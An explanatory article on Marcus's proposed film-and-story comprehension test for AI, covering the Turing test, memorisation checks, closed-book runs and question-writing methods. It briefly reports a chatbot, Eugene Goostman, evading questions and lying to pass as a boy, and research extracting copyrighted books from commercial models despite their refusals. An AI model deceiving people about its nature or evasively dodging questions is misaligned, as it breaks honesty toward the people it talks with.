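# Watching a film or reading a novel as a test of machine understanding

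## The proposal to test machines on films and stories

The comprehension challenge is a proposed test of machine intelligence. A computer program takes in an arbitrary film, television programme or story that the program's makers did not choose, then answers any question an ordinary viewer or reader could answer, such as who the characters are, what they want and why one of them lied. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist then at New York University, proposed it in June 2014 in the *New Yorker* essay "What Comes After the Turing Test?" He offered it as a replacement for the Turing test, which a chatbot had supposedly passed two days before.

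### The Turing test and Eugene Goostman

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing proposed the older test, replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game. An interrogator trades typed messages with two hidden players, a person and a machine, and then says which is which. The machine tries to mislead the interrogator, and the person tries to help. Turing wanted to know whether the interrogator would go wrong as often as when the players are a man and a woman and the man tries to mislead. He predicted that in about fifty years, computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes.

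The University of Reading used that forecast as the pass mark for a contest at the Royal Society in London on 7 June 2014. According to the university's *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014), a program passed if judges took it for a human more than 30 per cent of the time in five-minute conversations. Thirty judges each took part in five sessions, writing to a person and a program side by side. One program, Eugene Goostman, fooled 33 per cent of the judges, or ten people by the count of Bennie Mols, a science writer who served as a judge and described the day in *Communications of the ACM*. Goostman posed as a 13-year-old boy from Odessa. Vladimir Veselov, one of its makers, explained that the boy could claim to know anything, but his age made gaps in his knowledge plausible.

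Stuart Shieber, a computer scientist at Harvard, replied in *No the Turing Test has not been passed* (2014) that the judges had identified the program correctly almost 70 per cent of the time, whereas Turing's test requires them to do no better than chance. The figure of 70 per cent in Turing's paper was a prediction about an easier game. The judges also had only five minutes to hold both conversations at once, which another judge estimated was enough for four or five exchanges with each player. Shieber saw nothing in Goostman's methods that was new since ELIZA, a 1960s program that turned its users' sentences into replies.

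The computer scientist Scott Aaronson published a transcript that week, *My Conversation with “Eugene Goostman,” the Chatbot that’s All Over the News*, that shows these evasions. When he asked whether a shoebox or Mount Everest was bigger, the program replied that it could not choose right now and asked where he was from. It said that a camel has "Something between 2 and 4" legs, perhaps three, and gave the same answer for an ant. Marcus had tried an earlier version. In a radio interview that month, NPR's *Moving Beyond The Turing Test To Judge Artificial Intelligence*, he recalled asking whether it read the *New Yorker*. It replied that it read so many books that it could not remember which ones.

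Marcus blamed the format as much as the program. To win, a machine has to lie whenever the truth would give it away, and evading the question is often the safest way to do so. Turing had expected some of this. He thought a well-programmed machine would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, and in one of his sample exchanges the witness, asked for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, declines because it never could write poetry. Turing's paper also suggests a better test. He compared the game to an oral examination, which shows whether a candidate understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion", and imagined an examiner questioning a machine about a sonnet. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in the first line, and the witness replies that it wouldn't scan. "A winter's day" would scan, but the witness says nobody wants to be compared to one. The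 examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day and that Mr Pickwick would hardly mind the comparison. The witness answers that the phrase means a typical winter's day, not a special one. A few questions like these would have exposed Goostman. The comprehension challenge is close to this oral examination, except that the machine doesn't have to pass as human.

Programs have improved greatly since 2014, and the better ones now pass short versions of the Turing test. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, had participants write for five minutes to a person and a program at the same time. When instructed to adopt a humanlike persona, the language model GPT-4.5 was judged to be the human 73 per cent of the time, against 23 per cent for ELIZA. Programs can also be hard to identify in Finnish. Over the 36 games in *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026),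 the judges' final verdicts were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times. When Temtsin (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, removed the time limit, only one participant mistook the model for a person, but the model was the older GPT-4, so the result cannot be attributed to the extra time alone. Marcus's complaint still applies to all three studies, since a pass shows that a program can play a part convincingly, and GPT-4.5 had been instructed to play one.

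### Marcus's alternative

In *Am I Human?*, Marcus (2017) repeated the wording of his 2014 essay, calling for a program that could watch "any arbitrary TV program or YouTube video" and answer questions about its content. He called this "a Turing Test for the twenty-first century". His two sample questions were why Russia invaded Crimea and why Walter White considered taking out a hit on Jesse, his partner in *Breaking Bad*, an American series about a chemistry teacher who becomes a drug manufacturer. He said on NPR that, to follow an episode of that series, the program would have to build up ideas over time about what each character does, what motivates them and where the conflict lies.

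Anyone who follows the news can answer the sample question about why Russia invaded Crimea without seeing the video, so a good answer is weak evidence that a program understood the video. The question about Walter White can't be answered from general knowledge, because the story is fictional and the reasons are spread over many episodes, in what Jesse knows and what White stands to lose. But a program could find those reasons in a plot summary, and many summaries of *Breaking Bad* existed by 2014.

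Marcus's later versions close that gap and add questions about tone. In *Not on the Best Path*, a late 2024 interview with Leah Hoffmann, he said that a system should watch a film, build a model of what is going on, and explain why a line is funny or where the irony in a scene lies. He thought AI still couldn't do this, and said he would be impressed when a system could do it with new films that were not in its training data (the text, images and other material from which a model learns). Film and novel tests were by then two of the five conditions in the wager on human-level machine intelligence that Marcus offered in 2022 in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*. They reappear in the bet that Marcus and Brundage agreed in December 2024 in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, which also requires the system watching the film to "know when to laugh".

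Francesca Rossi, then president of the International Joint Conferences on Artificial Intelligence, read the 2014 essay and suggested to Marcus that they make the test a reality. The roboticist Manuela Veloso joined them, and in January 2015 they gathered about 50 researchers in Austin, Texas. The group gave up on finding a single successor to Turing's test because they thought no single event could measure intelligence, just as none measures athletic ability. They settled on a competition with several events. *Beyond the Turing Test* (Marcus, Rossi and Veloso, 2016) introduced the candidates, including school science exams, a construction task for robots, and open-ended questions about films, videos, podcasts and stories.

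### What "comprehension" means

Marcus developed the film-and-story event with Praveen Paritosh, a research scientist at Google. In *Toward a Comprehension Challenge, Using Crowdsourcing as a Tool*, Paritosh and Marcus (2016) took their definition of comprehension from research on human readers. To comprehend a text is to grasp its meaning "as a connected whole", beyond the meaning of its words and sentences. Readers do this by connecting the parts of the text to one another and to what they already know. They rely mainly on links of reference and cause. Reference lets a reader recognise the stranger in chapter twelve as the brother from chapter two, while cause connects the brother's return to the letter that somebody burned.

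Even a single sentence can be hard for a machine to understand. Paritosh and Marcus discussed the Winograd schema, a puzzle of one or two sentences in which the solver must work out what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy would not fit into the suitcase because it was too big," the word "it" refers to the trophy, but if "big" is changed to "small," it refers to the suitcase. Solving the puzzle takes some common sense about objects and containers, but the puzzle is only a line long. In a story, the facts needed to answer a question may be hundreds of pages apart, with nothing in the text to show that they are connected.

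Readers of picture stories also have to infer what isn't shown. Şimşek, Papenmeier and colleagues (2026), in *Timing Matters*, give an example from *A Boy, a Dog, and a Frog*, a children's picture story. In one panel the boy and the dog run toward a branch, and two panels later they are in the pond. If the middle panel is blank, the reader infers the stumble. Psychologists call this a bridging inference, and it takes effort. In earlier experiments, people looked longer at the final picture when the one before it was missing.

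*Validating a Reading Comprehension Assessment for College Students* summarises the psychologist Walter Kintsch's model of reading, which divides what a reader takes from a text into levels. The surface structure consists of the words and grammar. The textbase consists of the ideas in the text and the links between them. The situation model is the reader's understanding of the circumstances the text describes, formed by adding background knowledge. This understanding is roughly what Marcus means by a model of what is going on in a film.

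The levels help to sort the questions that Paritosh and Marcus would ask a program about a newly published spy thriller. The textbase may be enough to answer where the protagonist lived, since a single sentence could give the address. Explaining why the protagonist flew to Moscow probably requires information from several chapters and some idea of what spies do. The text may never state whether the CIA director was good or evil, and a reader may change their mind about it more than once before the end. Paritosh and Marcus also wanted to ask how the story makes its reader feel.

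They also noted that comprehension consists of several skills. In a 1944 study of reading tests, Frederick Davis distinguished nine, from knowing what words mean to recognising tone and inferring a writer's purpose, and later research on human readers also found many distinct skills. A program that never loses track of a name but misses every joke could therefore get the same total score as one with the opposite faults.

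### Why films and fiction

Paritosh and Marcus chose films and stories because they test abilities that written examinations overlook. Examinations such as the SAT, which American universities use in admissions, are designed to separate strong human readers from weak ones, so they leave out questions that nearly everybody would get right. Those are the interesting questions to ask a machine. Following a film takes no specialist training, and the standard Paritosh and Marcus had in mind was what "we expect of any teenager". If a program passes professional examinations but cannot say why the family in a comedy stopped speaking to each other, the failure suggests that it lacks something the examinations did not measure.

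Stories can also be about anything. The language systems that Paritosh and Marcus described in 2016 could handle narrow domains, such as extracting cinema times and restaurant addresses from text. In a test on arbitrary stories, the next story may depend on a will, a football match or a broken boiler, so the program's makers cannot build in the relevant facts one subject at a time.

A test on a film also prevents a program from using Goostman's method of evading questions. "I don't remember" is a natural reply in a conversation between strangers, but it is a wrong answer about a film the program has just watched, and the examiner can check every other answer against the film. A program might still recite a published synopsis or guess from the way a question is phrased.

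It is less clear whether films and novels are one test or two. Şimşek and colleagues draw on a theory that people use one general comprehension skill for written and visual narratives, and they cite findings that people divide a story into events in much the same way in either form. In their own experiment, they put text into picture stories and pictures into written ones. People managed the switch but took modestly longer to view the stories, especially the panel where the form changed. A machine might not manage the switch, and could read novels well but watch films badly.

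"Ordinary" also needs defining. Paritosh and Marcus accepted that comprehension is relative to a population, since second-graders take different things from a story than doctors do, and viewers from another country may miss references that seem obvious to a local audience. Whoever sets the test has to decide whose understanding counts as the standard.

### What running the test involves

Researchers usually run these tests with a dataset or benchmark, a fixed collection of stories or films with questions and accepted answers. One early example, MCTest (2013), contains about 600 fictional stories. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, wrote the stories, the multiple-choice questions, and both the right answers and some plausible wrong ones.

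The programs tested today are mostly language models. A plain language model takes in only text, so watching a film requires a multimodal model, which also takes in images, sound or video. Software first splits the input into tokens, the units a model processes, which may be pieces of words or patches of images or sound. A model's context window is the number of tokens it can take in at once. A long novel or the images in a film can fill the context window, and the tester then has to decide what to thin out, summarise or drop.

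Testers first have to choose a work that the model did not see in training, and whose reviews and synopses it did not see either. They then need questions that cover the whole story, and Paritosh and Marcus devised a three-player game for writing them. Some of the questions have to deal with motives, irony and jokes, on which even careful viewers disagree. The model must receive the film with its pictures and sound, or the whole novel. Someone then has to mark the answers and set a pass mark, which means little without scores from people who saw or read the same work. If money is at stake, judges have to decide what the terms of the bet require. People have argued about how to interpret a pass since the 1970s, when researchers first wrote programs that answered questions about simple stories.

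## Choosing a film or book the machine does not already know

A famous film or novel makes a poor test of comprehension because the training data of most language models covers it. Encyclopedias summarise the plot, fans post scripts and subtitles, critics write reviews, and the training data may include a book's full text. A model that can explain why Walter White considered having Jesse killed may be repeating a fan's account of episodes the model never processed. Before writing any questions, a tester needs to find out how much the model already knows about the work.

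### What models remember of books

In *Speak, Memory*, Chang, Soni and colleagues (2023) ran an early check on ChatGPT and GPT-4. They collected passages of 40 to 60 tokens from 571 works of fiction. Each passage contained a single name, that of a character, which they blanked out and asked the models to supply. In one passage, someone comes through a door with a cup of tea, with no hint of who it is. One of the researchers tried the task without looking anything up and got every name wrong. GPT-4 supplied the right name for 98 per cent of the passages from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, 76 per cent from the first Harry Potter novel and 57 per cent from *1984*.

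Most books scored far lower. GPT-4 averaged about 24 per cent on novels published before 1923 and on science fiction and fantasy, but only 3 per cent on bestsellers and 2 per cent on English-language fiction from outside the United States and Britain. Among books out of copyright, those quoted on more web pages scored higher. The models were also better at estimating when a book first came out, or how much time passes in a scene, for books they had memorised. When they guessed a name wrongly, they tended to give one from a book they had memorised well, so a famous novel can also distort answers about an obscure one.

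Two years later, *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) measured how much of 200 books was stored in each of 14 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. At closely spaced points throughout each book, the researchers gave the model 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They counted a passage as memorised if that probability was at least 0.1 per cent, which is very high for so long a string. Most models had memorised little of most books. But Llama 3.1 70B, a model from Meta, had memorised nearly all of *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel, though almost nothing of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey. As a control, the researchers ran the same procedure on four books from 2025, after the model's training data ended, and found only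 copyright notices and popular quotations.

Commercial chatbots usually refuse to recite a book, but they may still have memorised it. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) recovered copyrighted text from all four commercial models they tried. One model produced almost all of two copyrighted books, although most attempts on the eleven books tested recovered a tenth of the text or less. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) studied 81 books by 47 authors and found that models from three companies had memorised the same parts of the same books. Switching to another company's model is therefore unlikely to make a familiar book suitable for the test.

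Even if a model cannot reproduce a sentence of *Sandman Slim*, its training data may include a review that gives away the ending, and that can be enough to make a comprehension test unreliable. A low score for memorised text is therefore weak evidence that a book is safe to use.

### What models remember of films

Models can also recognise films from single frames. In *DIS-CO*, Duarte, Zhao and colleagues (2025) took 14,000 frames from 100 films and asked multimodal models to name the film, without giving them options. Some frames showed main characters, while others showed only landscapes, objects or minor figures. On these harder frames, GPT-4o named the older films correctly 34 per cent of the time, compared with 0.2 per cent for films from 2024, after its training data ended. Ten people tried a sample of the same images and were right 19 per cent of the time when they had seen the film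 and 2.3 per cent when they had not. Recognising a frame doesn't mean knowing the story, but a model that can identify a film from a shot of scenery can connect it to everything it has learnt about that film.

*Long Story Short* (Ghermi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested how well language models could answer questions about films when given only the title. On MovieQA, a 2016 question set about commercial films, scores ranged from 10 per cent for the weakest model to 79.2 per cent for the strongest. They rose roughly in step with the models' results on a general-knowledge exam, so famous films are less useful for testing more capable models. On the paper's own set of 979 questions about 95 amateur short films, no model scored above 24 per cent.

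To find out where the answers came from, Ghermi and colleagues took the clues away from GPT-4 one at a time:

| What GPT-4 received | Commercial films (per cent correct) | Amateur short films (per cent correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Question and film title | 71.3 | 18.3 |
| Question without the title | 53.9 | 17.1 |
| Question without the title or the characters' names | 31.4 | 15.9 |

For commercial films, 40 points depended on identifying the film in question. The remaining 31 probably came from sensible guessing and from plots that are recognisable without names. In a separate run, replacing the correct title with a random famous one pushed the score below what the model achieved with no title, evidently because the model used the title to recall a particular story and recalled the wrong one.

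### The closed-book run

The title-only experiment is a closed-book run, in which the tester asks the questions without supplying the work. Every test on a film or novel needs one, because a score with the work means little without a closed-book score to compare it with.

Suppose a model answers 60 per cent of the questions about a film correctly in the closed-book run and 85 per cent after watching it. With the film, the model gained 25 of the 40 points it had been missing, or 62.5 per cent. In general, if C is the closed-book score and W the score with the work, both in per cent, the share of missing points gained is (W − C) / (100 − C). A second model that scores 10 per cent closed-book and 80 per cent with the film has a lower final score than the first, but it gained 70 of its 90 missing points, or 78 per cent, which is better evidence that it followed the film.

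The calculation assumes that a model keeps the answers it already had, but it may lose some. If the first model lost five of its original points after watching, it must have gained 30 of the missing 40 to reach 85, so the tester should compare the two runs question by question. The formula is also unreliable when the closed-book score is very high. A model that goes from 95 to 97 per cent has gained two of the five missing points, which is two answers on a test of 100 questions.

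The instructions given to the model also affect the result. *RECON* (2026), a test of models' memory over long case files, used the same prompt and settings in both conditions, except that it told the model in the closed-book run that it had no file. It also let the models abstain. This shows what a model confidently believes, but it hides lucky guesses, which can still raise the score when the model has the work. For the calculation above, it is safer to require an answer in both runs.

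Even a careful closed-book run can underestimate how much a model remembers. Cooper and colleagues found that longer extracts from a book led models to reproduce more memorised text. Giving a model a whole novel may have the same effect, since the early chapters could help it recall an ending that it did not recall from the question alone. The 62.5 per cent in the example is therefore closer to an upper limit on what the film contributed than to an exact figure.

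Testers can also use the closed-book run to discard questions. For *SagaScale* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a model wrote 11,584 questions about 103 novels with help from online encyclopedias. Four leading models then tried the questions without the books, and the researchers dropped any question that even one of them got right. This and two other checks left 1,124 questions, and most of the losses came from the closed-book step. No model scored above 11.7 per cent on the remaining questions closed-book, while the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 79.6 per cent with the full text. By the formula, the novels supplied at least 77 per cent of the points it missed without them. *RECON* dropped a question only if two of three models got it right, which removed 190 of 1,604.

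The strict rule discards questions that one model answered correctly by luck. It may also skew the remaining questions toward minor events, because models are most likely to know a novel's central ones. Both rules account only for the models that took part, and a later model may know more.

### Finding or making an unfamiliar work

The most direct remedy is to choose a work released after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data ends. The new spy thriller that Paritosh and Marcus imagined would qualify, and NoCha, a question set about recent novels, uses the same approach. Ghermi and colleagues tested this approach on the 50 most popular films of each year. Given only the titles, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered more than 80 per cent of the questions about films from before 2021, and notably fewer about films released after their cutoffs. The models still scored high on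 some later films, most of which retold a famous novel or an older film, as *Dune: Part Two* and *Wicked* do. Duarte and colleagues found that models could sometimes identify a film released after their cutoff because the studio had announced it earlier.

New works also become familiar to models quickly. The 2024 films were new to GPT-4o, but a model trained in 2026 may have been trained on two years of reviews and discussion of them. A tester who relies on new releases therefore needs a new work and new questions for each generation of models. Unless the tester also runs the older models on the new test, scores from different years are hard to compare, because a rise could come from a better model or an easier film.

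An unpublished work avoids the problem of dates. For *Reading Subtext*, Subbiah, Zhang and colleagues (2024) paid nine writers for 25 short stories that had never appeared online. The writers consented after reading how the researchers would use their work, and the researchers asked the model companies not to train on the stories or store them for long. To check that the stories were unfamiliar, the researchers measured perplexity, which is high when a model predicts the next token badly. The stories scored between 9.2 and 21.6 on a small Llama 2 model, compared with 1.3 for the first chapter of *Pride and Prejudice*. GPT-4 and Claude did not provide the figures needed for this check, so the evidence that the stories were unfamiliar to them is indirect. The longest story was under 9,900 tokens, while the English novels in Du and colleagues' set average over 250,000. Commissioning a novel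 or a feature film would cost far more, and outsiders could not check the questions until the tester released the work, which would then no longer be secret.

Obscure works are cheaper. *STORYSUMM* (2024) took 32 stories, mostly under a page long, from two Reddit forums where amateurs post fiction that probably nobody has summarised. Ghermi and colleagues collected amateur films with characters and plots from YouTube and Vimeo. These average under 13 minutes, so they cannot test whether a model would remember the first act of a feature film by the last. The films, questions and answers are also public, so a future model may train on them.

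A tester can also disguise a famous work. *∞Bench* (2024) made "fake novels" by replacing the names of main characters. *Beyond Math* (Jiang and Ferraro, 2024) measured how renaming affects scores on television, film and novel tasks. Giving characters names from another culture, such as Jie Zhang and Xiaoling Wang for Sheldon and Amy, made models much worse at recognising the source. GPT-4o's score at identifying who was speaking in a television scene fell from 78.2 to 32.0, but its score on the personalities of characters in novels fell only from 56.0 to 52.0. Human accuracy on renamed items changed by at most 2.2 points, so the new names had not made the questions much harder in themselves.

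Renaming the characters in a novel doesn't hide the plot, so a model may still recognise a story about a boy wizard. Renaming can also make the text conflict with what the model remembers. In *MemoReason* (2026), all nine models did significantly worse on documents with replaced names and facts when the replacement changed the right answer, but only three did when the answer stayed the same. A model may therefore score lower on a disguised novel because its memory of the original interferes, as well as because it had been relying on that memory. Films are even harder to disguise, because actors say the names aloud and the images alone can identify the film.

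An evaluator can go further and change the story itself. *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026) inserted invented facts about the characters into Balzac's *La Comédie humaine*, a cycle of about two million tokens, so that the answers could come only from the text supplied. An inserted fact mostly tests whether a model can find a sentence, so a test of comprehension needs a change that affects the rest of the story. For example, if an editor lets a burned letter survive, the brother who came home because it was burned may have no reason to return, and each later chapter in which he appears needs rewriting.

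### Copyright and web search

Copyright encourages testers to use the works that models have memorized best. Anyone may share a novel in the public domain, but old classics were among the best-memorized books in Chang and colleagues' experiment. Du and colleagues also used copyrighted novels, but their published data include only the public-domain ones, so anyone repeating the whole test must find the others. Ghermi and colleagues turned to amateur films partly because copyright restricts access to commercial ones. Duarte and colleagues published 140 frames from each film and argued that this was fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without permission, but 140 frames are not enough to test a model on the whole story. For a film still in cinemas, there is usually no lawful copy to give the model until the home release, and by then reviews have been available for some time.

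A model with a search tool can look up the ending of a film that opened yesterday, however early its training data stopped. Published novels are exposed too. Before keeping a question, Du and colleagues had a model with web access confirm the answer online, so somebody with a search engine could probably answer many of the surviving questions without opening the book. The tester should disconnect the machine from the web in both runs. If the system cannot work without search, a closed-book run with search switched on at least shows how much the web supplies. The tester should repeat that run on the day of the test, because reviews and summaries of a new film appear quickly.

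### How much ignorance a test can demand

Human viewers also bring knowledge to a film. They expect the first suspect in a murder mystery to be innocent, and someone watching the fifth episode of a series has usually seen the first four. The 2024 bet between Marcus and Brundage uses the words "previously unseen", which nobody would take to rule out this kind of knowledge in a person. A fair test can require that the machine has not encountered the work or any account of its plot, in training or through search, but it would be odd to require that it had never encountered a murder mystery.

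It can be hard to tell whether a machine already knows a story or is guessing well. To help separate the two, the tester can give the closed-book questions to people who have not seen the film. If they get 20 per cent right from the title and the wording, a machine that also gets 20 per cent has no obvious advantage. If the machine gets 60 per cent, it has probably encountered the story before.

When the test uses a sequel or series, the machine and the human viewers should have the same background. The tester can give the machine the earlier episodes or choose a film that stands alone. Renaming the characters in a long-running series makes the test harsher, because it also removes what an ordinary fan knows. A regular viewer recognises Sheldon from the way he talks, so some of the 46 points that GPT-4o lost on naming speakers may come from losing this legitimate knowledge.

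Films about real events are the hardest case, since a model can answer many questions about them from its knowledge of history. Searching the training data for copies of the test would not reveal this problem. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) makes the same point about tests of web-searching models, which can know the facts a question asks for from training even if the question never appeared there. Du and colleagues accepted only fiction for this reason. A tester who uses a historical drama can still ask about invented characters and scenes, and leave out questions that a reader could answer from a history book.

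## Writing questions that cover the whole story

A tester who has chosen an unfamiliar film or book could easily write twenty questions about its opening, but a machine could answer them all without following the rest of the story. Paritosh and Marcus propose that a test should cover every question and answer that people would expect other people to learn or infer from the work. For their spy thriller, that includes who did what to whom, which character leaked the secrets, what the secrets were and what the enemy planned to do with them. They leave the list open, and the hard part is working out what else belongs on it.

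They also complained that test makers rarely explain why they include some questions and leave out others. They proposed the Crowdsourced Comprehension Challenge, in which ordinary people produce the questions by playing a game many times, so that no single curator makes that choice.

### The three-person game

Each game has a reader, a guesser and a judge. The organisers draw the players from the population whose understanding they want to measure and assign the roles at random. The reader and the judge see the film or read the story, but the guesser doesn't. The reader tries to prove they know the work, while the guesser pretends to know it. The judge can rely only on their answers, because the players get new screen names every round and can't communicate in any other way.

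A random draw at the start of each round decides whether the reader or the guesser writes a question. Both players answer it separately. The judge sees the two answers without names and picks the one that seems to come from the reader. The judge earns a point for a correct pick, and the player the judge picked earns a point either way, so a guesser can score with a convincing answer. The reader earns nothing for asking a question that the guesser can answer correctly from general knowledge or earlier rounds.

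After each round, the question and answers go up on a whiteboard that all three players can see. The judge's task is easy at first because the guesser knows nothing about the story. But the guesser writes the question in about half the rounds and can ask who the characters are and where the story takes place. The reader has good reason to answer correctly, because they need to convince the judge. As the whiteboard fills, the guesser's answers improve, and the reader has to look for parts of the story that nobody has mentioned. The game ends when new questions no longer help the judge beat chance, which is 50 per cent with two answers to choose from.

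Paritosh and Marcus borrowed from Turing's imitation game and from the ESP game, which Luis von Ahn designed for labelling pictures. In the ESP game, two partners see the same picture and win the round if they type the same label, so each has to think about what the other would notice.

### The baby shoes example

They illustrated their game with a six-word story that legend credits to Ernest Hemingway: "For sale: baby shoes, never worn." The example runs to six rounds, and the judge also answers each question as a check on the reader. Five of the questions went as follows:

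| Question | Reader | Guesser | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it a happy story? | No | Yes | No |
| What's for sale? | Shoes | Jewelry | Shoes |
| How many characters are in the story? | One | One | One |
| What's happening to the shoes? | Being sold | Being bought | Being sold |
| When were the shoes worn? | Never | Once | Never |

The guesser first asked whether the story was happy, and guessed wrong. That answer made the reader easy to spot, but it also told the guesser the mood of the story. The question about the number of characters didn't help the judge, since all three players said one. Three could also have been a reasonable answer, counting the parents and the baby.

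The sixth question, who the shoes were for, drew three answers: nobody, a baby, and the protagonist. Two of these came from people who had read the six-word story. "Nobody" and "a baby" are both defensible, because the story doesn't say whether the baby died or never arrived. This question comes closer than the other five to what makes the story sad, and it is the only one on which the reader and the judge disagreed. In one of the six rounds, the judge picked the guesser, who won the point.

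### Whether the game covers the story

Suppose the players have finished a game about a novel, and the whiteboard doesn't mention a letter that somebody burned in chapter three. The reader could ask about the letter, the guesser would probably get it wrong, and the judge would see the difference. If the reader can't find any such question, someone who has studied the whiteboard can answer as well as someone who has read the novel, so Paritosh and Marcus treat the finished whiteboard as comprehensive.

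This reasoning depends on the players, because a reader who has forgotten the letter will never ask about it, and a bored reader may run out of questions long before covering the whole story. The organiser may also find it hard to know when the judge has stopped beating chance. A judge who guesses at random gets at least eight of ten rounds right about 5 per cent of the time, so an organiser might require eight before accepting that the judge can still tell the players apart. But a judge who can pick the reader 70 per cent of the time would fall short of eight in about 62 per cent of ten-round runs, and the organiser would then end the game too early.

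Paritosh and Marcus expected games about the same work to yield different questions, because players differ and each question depends on the ones before it. Their solution was to run the game repeatedly, pool the whiteboards, and have other crowd workers remove duplicates and faulty questions. The overlap between games also gives a rough estimate of how many questions are missing. Suppose one game yields 60 questions and another yields 50, with 40 appearing in both. The second group of players found 40 of the first group's 60 questions, or two thirds. If they also found two thirds of all possible questions, there are about 75 in total, and the two groups together found 70. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way. The estimate is likely to be too low, because players in every game notice the prominent events and may miss the same obscure ones.

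Pooling doesn't help with obvious questions, because the scoring discourages readers from asking them in any game. Paritosh and Marcus wanted such questions in the test, and they cited a set of science questions by the computer scientist Ernest Davis that includes "Is it possible to fold a watermelon?" But a reader would earn nothing for a question like that in their game. A reader of the spy thriller would also earn nothing for asking whether the protagonist was still in Washington after landing in Moscow, even though a machine that loses track of where people are might get this wrong.

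The same rule also has an advantage. If a question earned the reader a point, a person who had not seen the work usually could not answer it, so the question has already been through a kind of closed-book run. The machine still needs its own closed-book run, because it may know things that the guesser did not. The tester should also ask the machine each question separately. "When were the shoes worn?" reveals that the story has shoes in it, and a machine that receives all the questions at once can learn about the story from them, as the guesser did.

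The choice of players also affects which questions enter the pool, and Paritosh and Marcus saw this as a way to build tests for different ages, subjects and cultures. The guesser's background matters as much as the reader's. If the guesser knows a lot about naval history, the reader can't score with a question about a famous warship, so the pool may lose a question that most viewers could answer only by watching the film.

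Paritosh and Marcus wrote that their ideas still needed to be implemented and validated. Paritosh had already explored a version with groups of readers and guessers in place of individuals, which would make the result depend less on one forgetful player. A programmer's web application, *Iterative Crowdsourcing Comprehension Challenge Game*, implements the rules, but its documentation covers only installation and testing. Nobody appears to have published results from a game, so it is unknown whether players would keep going through a whole novel.

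### Deciding in advance what a reader must grasp

In *To Test Machine Comprehension, Start by Defining Comprehension*, Dunietz, Burnham and colleagues (2020) proposed that test makers decide what a reader must understand before they write any questions. They objected that test makers mostly looked for questions that machines would find hard, which they compared to training as a sprinter by copying whatever exercises in the gym look difficult. People left to choose their own questions also favour what interests them and rarely ask about what seems obvious, even when the story makes no sense without it.

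Their alternative, the Template of Understanding, is a list of questions to ask about the people, things and events in any short story. It draws on psychological research into what people keep track of as they read, and has four parts:

- **Spatial:** where everyone and everything is over the course of the story, and where events take place.
- **Temporal:** what happens, in what order, and how long each state of affairs lasts.
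- **Causal:** how one event or condition physically brings about another.
- **Motivational:** how the characters' beliefs, desires and emotions lead them to act.

One story annotated with the template is about a dog called Rover, who runs outside, barks when he feels the rain and runs back in. An annotator (a person trained to write out the answers) records that Rover is in the yard until he runs inside, and that it is still raining at the end. The annotator also has to explain why Rover runs in rather than staying out. If he stays out he will get wet, because rain falls on things that are outdoors, and he would prefer to stay dry, as most dogs would. The annotator has to explain each step in turn until they reach general knowledge, such as these facts about rain and dogs. The template therefore captures obvious facts that the three-person game leaves out.

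Five annotators tried the method on 12 stories. After sketching each scene, they agreed more about where things were. They gave similar reasons for events and actions but arranged those reasons differently, and they disagreed about which unstated events to include. To combine their records, Dunietz and colleagues suggested weighting each fact by how many annotators mentioned it.

They then tested a machine on two stories from a collection of English exams for Chinese school students. One annotator wrote out what a reader should understand, and turned each statement into a multiple-choice question. Every question had at least one companion that asked for the same information in different words. In one story, a man promises to guide Mr Green to a hotel but tricks him into driving the man home. One question was what happened when the two drove together, and its companion was how the man's directions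 turned out. The test had 201 questions in 98 groups, and a group counted as correct only if every question in it was correct. Two colleagues without technical degrees took the test, as did XLNet, a leading language model of 2019:

| Per cent correct | XLNet | Chance | Two people (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single questions, all | 37 | 15 | 96 |
| Single questions, spatial and temporal | 33 | 20 | 93 |
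| Single questions, causal and motivational | 38 | 13 | 97 |
| Groups, all | 20 | 4 | 93 |

People lost 3 points when they had to answer whole groups of questions correctly, while XLNet lost 17. This suggests that many of XLNet's correct answers came from luck or from the wording. Elemental Cognition, where the researchers worked, announced only that the system could answer 20 per cent of the questions, which was its score for whole groups. Its score for single questions was nearly twice as high.

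The template may not account for the whole drop from XLNet's score of about 82 per cent on the exam's own questions. The researchers wrote wrong answers that reused words from the story or differed only slightly from the right answer, which could have made the test harder whatever the questions were about. The experiment also covered only two stories, and models have improved enormously since. It is still useful for showing how many questions a short text can support. At 49 groups for a story of about a page, a 300-page novel would need nearly 15,000 groups.

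Dunietz and colleagues described the template as a minimum. It covers where the spy lived and why he flew to Moscow, but leaves out the thriller's message, its resemblance to other stories, and how it makes the reader feel. It also leaves out whether the CIA director was good or evil, except to the extent that his motives reveal it.

### A panel that tries its questions on people

In 2022, after Marcus offered Musk the wager, William Benzon, who trained as a literary critic, proposed that a panel of three to five experts choose the film, write about 20 questions by hand and explore the range of acceptable answers. They would then try the questions on ordinary people before the contest and give the written record to whoever was judging the bet. The teams entering machines would not see the questions beforehand, so they could not tune their systems to them.

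Benzon drafted sample questions on *Jaws*, the 1975 film about a shark that attacks swimmers off a summer resort. Several are about plain events. He asked how many sharks die in the film. The answer is two, because fishermen first kill the wrong one, and a good answer would also say how the two differ. He then asked how many people the shark kills. He counted five, including a fisherman who dies off screen, and said he had needed to check that death. Viewers learn of it only when other characters find the man's wrecked boat and body at night. Benzon thought a machine should get bonus credit for including the fisherman but should not fail for omitting him.

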